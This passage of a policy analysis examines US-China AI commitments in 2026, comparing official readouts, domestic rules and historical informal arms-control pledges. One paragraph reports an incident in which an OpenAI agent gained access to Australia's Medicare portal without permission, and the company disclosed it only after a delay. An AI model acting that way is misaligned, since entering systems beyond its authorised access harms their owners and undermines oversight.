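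The accord became more precise on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies to set dates. In the White House's wording, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "agreed" to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They "committed" to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Delegation remains low in the terms used by Abbott and colleagues, because the companies have handed the work to their own association.

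Deadlines make some breaches easy to see. On 1 January, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. It will be much harder to learn what the auditor found, because the reports go to the company's own board.

Breaking the accord may even have legal consequences, although the accord itself isn't law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it, but also describes an investigation of several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law and can act against deceptive business practices. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might face a case for misleading the public.

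Soft commitments sometimes become binding or more precise over time. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, emphasise that states and companies often prefer softer commitments, and the accord leaves open the possibility that legislators will later turn its measures into law. Governments took a similar path to protect the ozone layer, signing a binding but vague convention in 1985 and adding the Montreal Protocol, with precise rules, two years later. But even if the accord's measures became law, they would not slow anyone down, because a company could satisfy all four layers while doubling the speed at which it improves its models.

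### China's framework, laws and new organisation

China's AI Safety Governance Framework has a similar legal status to the accord. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It classifies the risks of AI, which in the revised version include loss of human control, and recommends ways for developers and users to reduce them, but it carries no penalties. Foreign governments can read the framework because it is public, whereas Beijing cannot read the American one.

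China also has binding rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the authorities, who can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. But the measures exempt developers that don't offer their technology to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a far more capable model and use it internally without breaching them.

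At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promoted, Xi Jinping urged other countries to ensure that AI "is always under human control", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. The think tank takes this as a sign that he is paying attention to the danger. That may be right, but on Fearon's test the remark is cheap talk, because a leader who planned to race would have no reason to avoid making it. A charter for the organisation could create real duties, but only among the states that joined. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai that July. None of those partnerships would give the United States a right to complain about a Chinese training run.

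Each government wants to see the other's domestic rules work before it accepts new ones. In a late-summer post, China's state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first prove that its rules are effective against its own companies, by publishing how it identifies dangerous models and submitting the companies to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met these demands already. That seems generous, because the framework is still secret and the only mandatory audits the think tank cites will begin in 2028, in one state. An American official could ask Beijing the same questions about what Chinese laboratories do before they release anything.

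### Duties with penalties

The European Union's AI Act goes further than either country's framework. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If breaking the rules gives the company an advantage worth €1 billion, and it can pay the fine and keep the advantage, even certain detection won't deter it. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. If withdrawal wiped out the whole advantage, the deterrence rule given earlier would require a chance of detection above 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 63%. In this example, deterrence depends more on whether the company loses its advantage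 than on the size of the fine.

Illinois has concentrated on detection. Its law SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, the Center for American Progress reports. Unlike the accord's signatories, a company covered by the law can't decide to stop having audits. But the audits will start well after the period in which Amodei feared a dangerous swarm of AI agents.

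Neither law binds a rival state. Companies owe these duties to Illinois or the European Union, and China's government can't enforce them. The AI Act applies to Chinese companies that put models on the European market, but it excludes military and national security systems, including the Chinese army's. It therefore doesn't cover the secret government project that worries negotiators most.

A government can usually repeal its own domestic rules. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. China had no right to object, because the United States had never promised it that the reports would continue. If the two countries promised each other in a treaty to keep such a rule in force and share what they learned, repealing it would breach an international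 obligation.

### A promise that Anthropic made to itself

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. This was unusually specific for a company's promise about its own conduct. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

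Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to drop its pledge, because no government had made it law and no competitor had offered anything in return. Dropping it did some damage to the company's reputation, which suggests that the pledge was more than empty talk, but the prospect of that damage wasn't enough to make the company keep it.

One fair defence of the change is that a company that pauses alone while competitors continue at full speed mostly changes who is in front, as Favaro and Clark argued that June. Anthropic also announced the revision rather than leaving the pledge in place and ignoring it. But a rival government will notice that the pledge disappeared once competition made it hard to keep, which is when a promise to pause would be needed. Amodei's later offer to slow down only by the length of the American lead has the same condition.

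An agreement between companies or states would remove part of the problem, because each party would limit itself in exchange for the others doing the same. The agreement would still need a rule to stop any party from changing its promise without the others' consent.

### What a government can see its own companies doing

A pacing agreement would depend on each country's national rules, even though those rules don't bind a rival. If the United States had no means of observing what American companies train, it couldn't honestly guarantee to China that none of them would train a model above some limit, because a company could exceed the limit without the government knowing.

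An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the Australian government only after a delay. Until then, Australian officials had to rely on their own monitoring to detect the intrusion. If the portal had been Chinese, the US government could not have warned China until it learned of the intrusion itself.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and China would likely use their planned incident channel if an AI agent got into another country's systems without permission. He said both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers voluntary reports from companies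 insufficient and wants mandatory reports, powers to investigate and a better view of how companies use models internally.

Domestic reporting deadlines also have to be short enough to meet international ones. A California law enacted in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If the United States promised to tell China about incidents within 72 hours, a company could obey the California law and still leave the United States 12 days late.

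China's government has more direct power over its companies, which should make it easier to demand information. But officials might not pass on bad news about a favoured laboratory, and the 2023 measures exempt internal development, so they give officials no routine way to learn of such news.

### Three political promises between rivals

Some people conclude from all this that only a binding treaty would be worth having. History gives them less support than one might expect.

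In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same, and Britain joined in. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November and then stopped. No treaty recorded the arrangement. Each side could detect large atmospheric explosions from a distance, but small underground ones were easy to miss, and preparations for a new series of tests were even easier to hide.

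At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union said it wouldn't test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Even so, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held back until the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again. It resumed on 1 September, and the United States followed with underground tests within about two weeks. By early November the Soviet Union had exploded more than fifty devices, including the most powerful bomb ever tested.

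The unwritten promise between enemies lasted almost three years, and everyone could see when it ended. But the Soviet Union had used the moratorium to prepare for more tests, and the other side learned of its decision to resume only days before the first explosion. The next year, President Kennedy ruled out another uninspected moratorium. Of the three cases, this one is the closest to an AI pause, in which a state could keep its promise not to train while it built data centres and stockpiled chips to use when it resumed.

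The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went better, although they were harder to check. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. The promises included no inspections, and satellite images can't show how many nuclear artillery shells are in a bunker.

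Both sides nevertheless withdrew thousands of weapons. The United States announced in July 1992 that it had completed its withdrawals. Russia reported substantial progress, but in 2004 American officials said they doubted that it had finished withdrawing its ground forces' weapons. Without inspections, neither government could settle whether it had.

The best explanation is that both governments wanted to be rid of these weapons. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and both Moscow and Washington feared that a rebellious unit might get hold of a nuclear shell. NATO had little use for short-range missiles that would land in a newly reunited Germany. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and the opportunity would have passed. Parallel announcements might also work for AI if American and Chinese leaders came to fear their own AI systems in the same way, but there is currently little sign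 that either government wants fewer advanced models.

In the last case, in September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither the US nor the Chinese government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its companies compete. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Victims and security companies could detect many intrusions and often trace them to Chinese groups, but it was much harder to prove that the state had ordered a theft, or that the thief meant to help a company rather than an intelligence agency.

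In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by Chinese groups. The fall had started in 2014, a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and in the weeks before the 2015 summit American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. China was also reorganising its armed forces and fighting corruption, either of which could have reduced hacking. In late 2018 a senior American official said that China was well beyond the limits of the deal, and the Justice Department charged two more alleged hackers that December. China denied the accusations.

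The pledge probably helped for a while because China risked sanctions if it broke it. As relations soured and Washington imposed tariffs for other reasons, China had less to lose by ignoring the pledge, because a penalty deters a country only if it expects to avoid the penalty by complying.

These cases suggest that a promise can hold without being legally binding. All three informal promises changed what governments did, or at least coincided with a change, while two binding treaties, the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, failed to prevent serious violations. Three cases are too few to show that legal form makes no difference. States may also choose informal promises when they expect to keep them easily, which would make such promises look more effective than they are. Still, the cases suggest that negotiators should worry more about whether each side will want to keep the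 promise, and what it can prepare in secret, than about whether the document is a treaty.

The ratings below are judgements. The second column lists the ratings for obligation, precision and delegation, in that order. For domestic law, these ratings apply to the duty on companies.

| Commitment | Legal rating | Owed to another state? | Law? | Can an outsider see a breach? | Does a breach cost anything? |
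|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 and its framework | Low, unknown, low | No | For agencies, not developers | Hardly: the framework is secret | Possibly, through export controls and pressure |
| White House Accord | Low, medium, low | No | No | Partly: dates are public, but audit reports go to the board | Reputation, and perhaps an FTC case |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Low, medium, low | No | No | Rarely | Little |
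| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | High, medium, high | No | Yes | For public services, not internal models | Yes: suspension of the service |
| Xi's speech at the World AI Cooperation Organization | Low, low, low | No | No | No: too vague | Little |
| EU AI Act | High, medium, high | Not to a rival power | Yes | Partly, through tests and incident reports | Yes: fines and withdrawal from the market |
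| Illinois SB 315 | High, medium, medium | No | Yes | Better once audits begin in 2028 | Yes, for the company |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023–26 | Low, medium, low | No | No | Partly: the company judged its own safety measures | Reputation |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Low, medium, low | Yes, politically | No treaty | Large tests yes, preparations no | The other side could resume |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Low, medium, low | Yes, politically | No treaty | Poorly | The other side could reverse its cuts |
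| Obama–Xi cyber pledge, 2015 | Low, medium, low | Yes, politically | No treaty | Intrusions often, motives rarely | Yes, while sanctions were a credible threat |

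## How to compare official statements from Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They talked about AI each time, and each time the two governments gave separate accounts of the result. To find out what they agreed, a reader has to compare those accounts, which takes seven steps:

1. Find both governments' original texts, or the fullest quotations from them.
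2. Ask who is speaking, and with what authority.
3. Compare the verbs, scope, dates and names.
4. Note what one side leaves out.
5. Check the translation and the intended audience.
6. Set the words beside what each government has done.
7. Apply the legal checklist given earlier.

The legal step comes last because a reader has to know what a government promised before asking whether the promise binds it.

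### Finding the original texts

A readout is one government's account of a meeting, though people often treat it as a joint text. After the Beijing summit, each government gave its own account of what the two presidents agreed. The American account was a White House fact sheet dated 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Chinese account of the AI discussions came two days later from Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, whose briefing was the basis for Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

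News reports are useful for finding official statements but risky to rely on for the exact wording. In September, two outlets quoted what was apparently the same remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent differently. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying "Nothing would matter if China pulled away on AI." The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* quotes him as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China were to pull away "from us". The meaning is the same in both versions, but an equally small difference in wording could change what a government has promised.

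### Who is speaking

Bessent's account of the AI talks with China carries considerable weight because he has been the main American voice on them. In July Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that he would lead the American delegation. He told a House committee that he is "the person who manages the relationship with China on AI", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

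But a Treasury secretary doesn't run the armed forces. When Bessent describes an understanding about military AI, he is reporting what the two presidents said, and he has a stake in how it is presented. Trump has much more authority over military AI but was less specific, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

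The choice of officials can also show how a government sees the subject. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the first official AI dialogue, in May 2024, while the foreign ministry's North American department led for China. In 2026 the Treasury took over the American side, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places that September's AI talks alongside trade consultations. Putting the Treasury in charge may help, because Treasury Secretary Bessent can trade concessions across subjects, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, much as worsening relations weakened the 2015 cyber pledge.

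On the Chinese side, statements by Xi or a named spokesman carry more weight than an editorial in a state newspaper, which can't commit China to anything. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes ordinary journalism, but its reports of what Xi told a foreign leader are close to official texts. Statements by scholars and commentators carry less weight. NDTV Profit quotes Victor Gao, of a Chinese think tank, as saying that China will never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, but he doesn't speak for the government.

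The same ranking applies to American statements. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development. A Chinese analyst would be wrong to report her view as American policy.

### Comparing verbs, dates and names

The White House published its account of the Washington summit, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's State Council published its own the next day. The passages on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), compare as follows:

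| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree" on establishing them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

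The passages are so alike that officials probably negotiated the wording before each government published its version. That makes them better evidence of an agreement than the separate accounts from May. But the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views", which the two governments can do without agreeing on anything.

The dates in the two texts differ slightly. A meeting in October would have fitted the American text but not the Chinese one. A meeting in late November would fit the Chinese text, but would fit the American one only if "by November" includes the whole month. This is probably careless drafting and does no harm in a promise to meet, but in a promise to stop a training run, the same difference could let a laboratory keep training for several more weeks.

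Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but news reports from Shenzhen do not make clear whether the dialogue itself met that month or produced anything. KJZZ said the trip led more to agreements to keep talking than to concrete changes. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, so both governments evidently counted the September talks as an exchange. Those talks were the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls them the first without that qualification, but *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) dates the previous official dialogue to May 2024, under Biden. The September talks therefore restarted a dialogue that the two governments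 had let lapse for more than two years.

The biggest disagreement in September was over a name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that the White House reported an agreement between the two sides to call AI "super intelligence". Trump made the weaker claim that Xi "seemed to like" the term. According to Mint, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus. Governments don't usually propose seeking a consensus they have already reached, and the State Council's own text uses "AI" throughout. The most natural reading is that Beijing declined to adopt the term while trying not to embarrass Trump.

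Mint's article correctly reports that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. But the same page has a box of AI-generated answers, which includes the claim that the new term "reflects both leaders' views". Someone who read only the box would think both sides accepted the American account.

The term "super intelligence" makes little practical difference while the White House uses it to mean AI in general. It could matter if a later American administration argued that "SI incidents" meant only accidents with systems beyond human ability. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who suggests talks on terminology as one of a few narrow areas where the two countries could cooperate.

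A more serious gap is the undefined scope of the incident channel. Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, but Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The governments were due to work out details in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The AI channel is separate from the military crisis communications that the two governments agreed to speed up in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

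### What one side leaves out

The White House fact sheet of 17 May lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of the Chinese market to American poultry. It doesn't mention AI. Guo, by contrast, said the two presidents had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it.

Beijing's official text mentioned the AI dialogue, but the White House left it out of its own document, which was about trade and purchases. The omission did not mean that Washington had refused the dialogue or that Beijing had invented it. Geopolitechs reproduces an interview in which Bessent had already said that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking", and the talks took place in September.

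Bessent had said that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Guo mentioned neither the protocol nor non-state actors. He spoke of the "progress of human civilization" and gave no date or agenda. At that stage the two governments had agreed to talk, but only the American side had publicly said what the talks would cover.

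Some invented numbers show how weak silence is as evidence. Suppose a reader starts out 50% sure that the presidents agreed on a dialogue. If they did, the White House might still leave it out of a fact sheet about trade 60% of the time. If they didn't, it would certainly leave it out. After seeing the omission, the reader's estimate should be

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 38%

Now suppose a Chinese spokesman would announce a real agreement 90% of the time and a nonexistent one 10% of the time. His announcement raises the estimated probability of an agreement from 38% to about 84%, which more than offsets the doubt created by the other side's omission.

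Governments also leave out what is awkward for them. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two accounts of the May summit. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, but the White House account didn't mention it. The White House listed rare earths, which American manufacturers need, but China's main readout didn't name them. Neither omission means the subject didn't come up.

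### Human involvement and human control

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding about military AI. He described it in three ways, all of which appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
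- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

These are different rules. Suppose a warship automatically shoots down incoming missiles because its crew couldn't react in time. Firing is a military decision, so a rule about "any" decision would forbid the system from acting alone, but a rule about "major" actions might well permit it. If a general ordered an attack and let drones choose their own targets, the drones would comply with the third version, because a human launched the operation, but they would break the first.

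"Involved" is a weak word, because an officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision even though he may have no real chance to disagree. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in comments to VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must remain with humans.

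The published Chinese account also differs. Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua doesn't report that Trump agreed. Xi's statement covers all AI and doesn't single out the armed forces. It is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks. VOA is the US government's international broadcaster and uses the administration's term "SI", so it had no obvious motive to play the agreement down. The silence is also more informative than it was in May, because Bessent presented the understanding as one of the trip's major achievements, and governments normally put those in writing. Perhaps the officials couldn't agree on wording in time, or the presidents exchanged general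 remarks that Bessent made sound more definite. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, asked the White House for more detail and had received no answer by publication.

The two governments' statements matched better after Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese government's summary of the meeting said the same. Because each government recorded the commitment itself, neither could easily claim later that the other had made it up. According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua University, calls the commitment an existing consensus and proposes extending it to other nuclear powers.

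| Statement | Where it appears | What it covers | What humans must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Both governments' accounts | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Keep control |
| Bessent on "any military decisions", 2026 | An American television interview | All military decisions that AI makes | Be involved |
| Bessent on "major military actions", 2026 | The same interview | Major actions only | Not leave AI to act alone |
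| Xi to Trump, 2026 | Xinhua | All AI | Keep control |

The 2024 statement covers far fewer decisions than anything said in Shenzhen, but it is clearer about them. Both governments also gave up little by making it, since neither is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. A rule about every military decision would restrict both armed forces much more, and it would be very hard to check, because inspectors can't watch how a weapon is used in the field.

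### Translation and audience

Guo's sentence about the dialogue exists in at least two English versions. In Xinhua's version, the presidents agreed "to hold dialogue between the two governments". In the version in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, they agreed "to launch an intergovernmental dialogue". The first could mean a single conversation, while the second sounds like a new institution. Chinese has no word for "a" or "the", so the translator must choose between "dialogue" and "a dialogue". Chinese verbs don't show tense either. The article that quotes the two September texts changes the Chinese "agree" to "agreed" by adding a "d" in brackets. An argument is therefore very weak if it depends on a verb's tense or on the word "a" or "the" in an English translation from Chinese.

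The two governments can mean different things by the same phrase, even when the translation is perfect. In May both adopted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu explains that in Washington the term often means reducing the risk of conflict between rivals. The Chinese foreign minister also took it to mean respecting China's "core interests", which include Taiwan, and keeping competition within "proper limits". The White House tied the phrase to "fairness and reciprocity".

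Washington and Beijing may mean different things by "human control." An American official may mean that an officer approves an attack. A Chinese official may also mean that the state stays in charge of what companies and their models do. Both governments could sincerely sign a statement about human control and still expect different things of each other.

A speaker's audience affects what they emphasise. On 8 September Bessent told a Breitbart News event, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Breitbart is a right-wing American outlet, and The Straits Times interpreted the remark as a message to Americans who object to data centres near their homes. On 10 November he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations, whose members generally favour contact with Beijing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes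 him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release.

Both speeches deserve to be taken seriously. In November Bessent also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, and by September he was already preparing for the AI talks. He told both audiences that the United States should stay ahead of China and talk to it about shared dangers, and those shared points are the safest guide to his position.

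### Words and acts

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. American rules had generally allowed such rentals as recently as April. Bessent said afterwards that "remote access has been curtailed". Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get, and only under licence.

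The timing fits what Bessent said about keeping the race separate from the rules on military AI. Beijing would also have inferred from it that safety talks would not get it better chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute had raised this difficulty in September, asking in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants China's help while restricting its computing power.

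Military plans make the Shenzhen understanding look less settled. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. This doesn't contradict Bessent, since the command could still require a human to approve every attack. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress had passed neither by late November. Such a law would be better evidence of American intentions than the interview. Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an enemy. If so, it has a reason to keep human involvement short.

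Actions need interpretation too. After Washington approved H200 sales, Beijing held them up. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* attributes this to Beijing's wish to avoid depending on American technology. In November, Bessent likewise attributed the small number of orders to China's effort to build its own chips. The holdup could be mistaken for a willingness to slow down, because China's AI companies were short of computing power and wanted the chips. The policy may delay some Chinese models, but its purpose is to let China develop AI without American permission.

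### Applying the legal checklist

The September texts are closer to a binding agreement than anything else the two governments produced on AI in 2026, because they match closely and record what the presidents agreed. They are still most likely political commitments. The passages on AI contain no clauses on ratification, withdrawal or disputes, and they set up a channel without saying when either side must use it. Even if a court found them binding, they would only require the two governments to maintain a channel and hold talks. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

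The Shenzhen understanding fails the first test on the checklist because there is no text that both governments accept. A judge treating it as a spoken agreement would first have to decide which of Bessent's three versions the presidents had agreed to.

### What each government has said about slowing down

In September Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." That is a reason not to pause alone, but it leaves open what the United States would do if China were willing to pause and could prove that it had. After Shenzhen, Bessent gave another reason, which is that Chinese models are dangerous and American frontier laboratories are the best defence against them. A pause by both sides wouldn't remove existing Chinese models, so on this argument he might refuse even a verified pause.

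Trump's remarks are harder to reduce to one position. In May he told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while competing, then added that he wanted some. In September he dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy". On 19 November he told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". The next day he announced the joint guardrails. He also told Fox that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

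Some of these statements are more consistent than they look. "Globalist regulation" suggests rules made by an international body, and a president can reject those while making a deal with one rival. The condition about trillions of dollars matters more for pacing. An incident channel or a ban on AI help with biological weapons would cost companies little, but a limit on how fast they may improve their models could cost them a great deal. Trump also said "whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the guardrails. What he calls guardrails are therefore unlikely to include a speed limit.

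It is also easy to overstate China's opposition to a slowdown. On 14 September a reporter asked Guo about Amodei's essay, in which Amodei had called for a slowdown and for continued limits on chip sales to China. Guo said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The day before, Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo's milder answer is the official one, and in it he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He objected to the essay's hostility towards China.

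Xi has asked several times for AI to stay under human control. In the summer he called for laws, technological monitoring, and systems for early warning and emergency response. In Washington he told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". These statements are more favourable to regulation than most of Trump's, and Xi has been more consistent. But a country could do everything Xi listed while training its models as fast as it can. In May Guo spoke in the same sentence of promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

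CCTV's late-summer post came closest to stating terms, with its two conditions on how Washington identifies dangerous models and on outside audits. The conditions carry less authority than Guo's official statements because they came from a state broadcaster, and CCTV didn't promise that China would slow down if Washington met them. They are still useful because American officials could ask Guo whether his government endorses them and what it would do in return.

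In their main public statements on AI in 2026, Xi and Guo neither refused nor offered to pause. Bessent's statement that China won't pause is therefore a prediction about Beijing.
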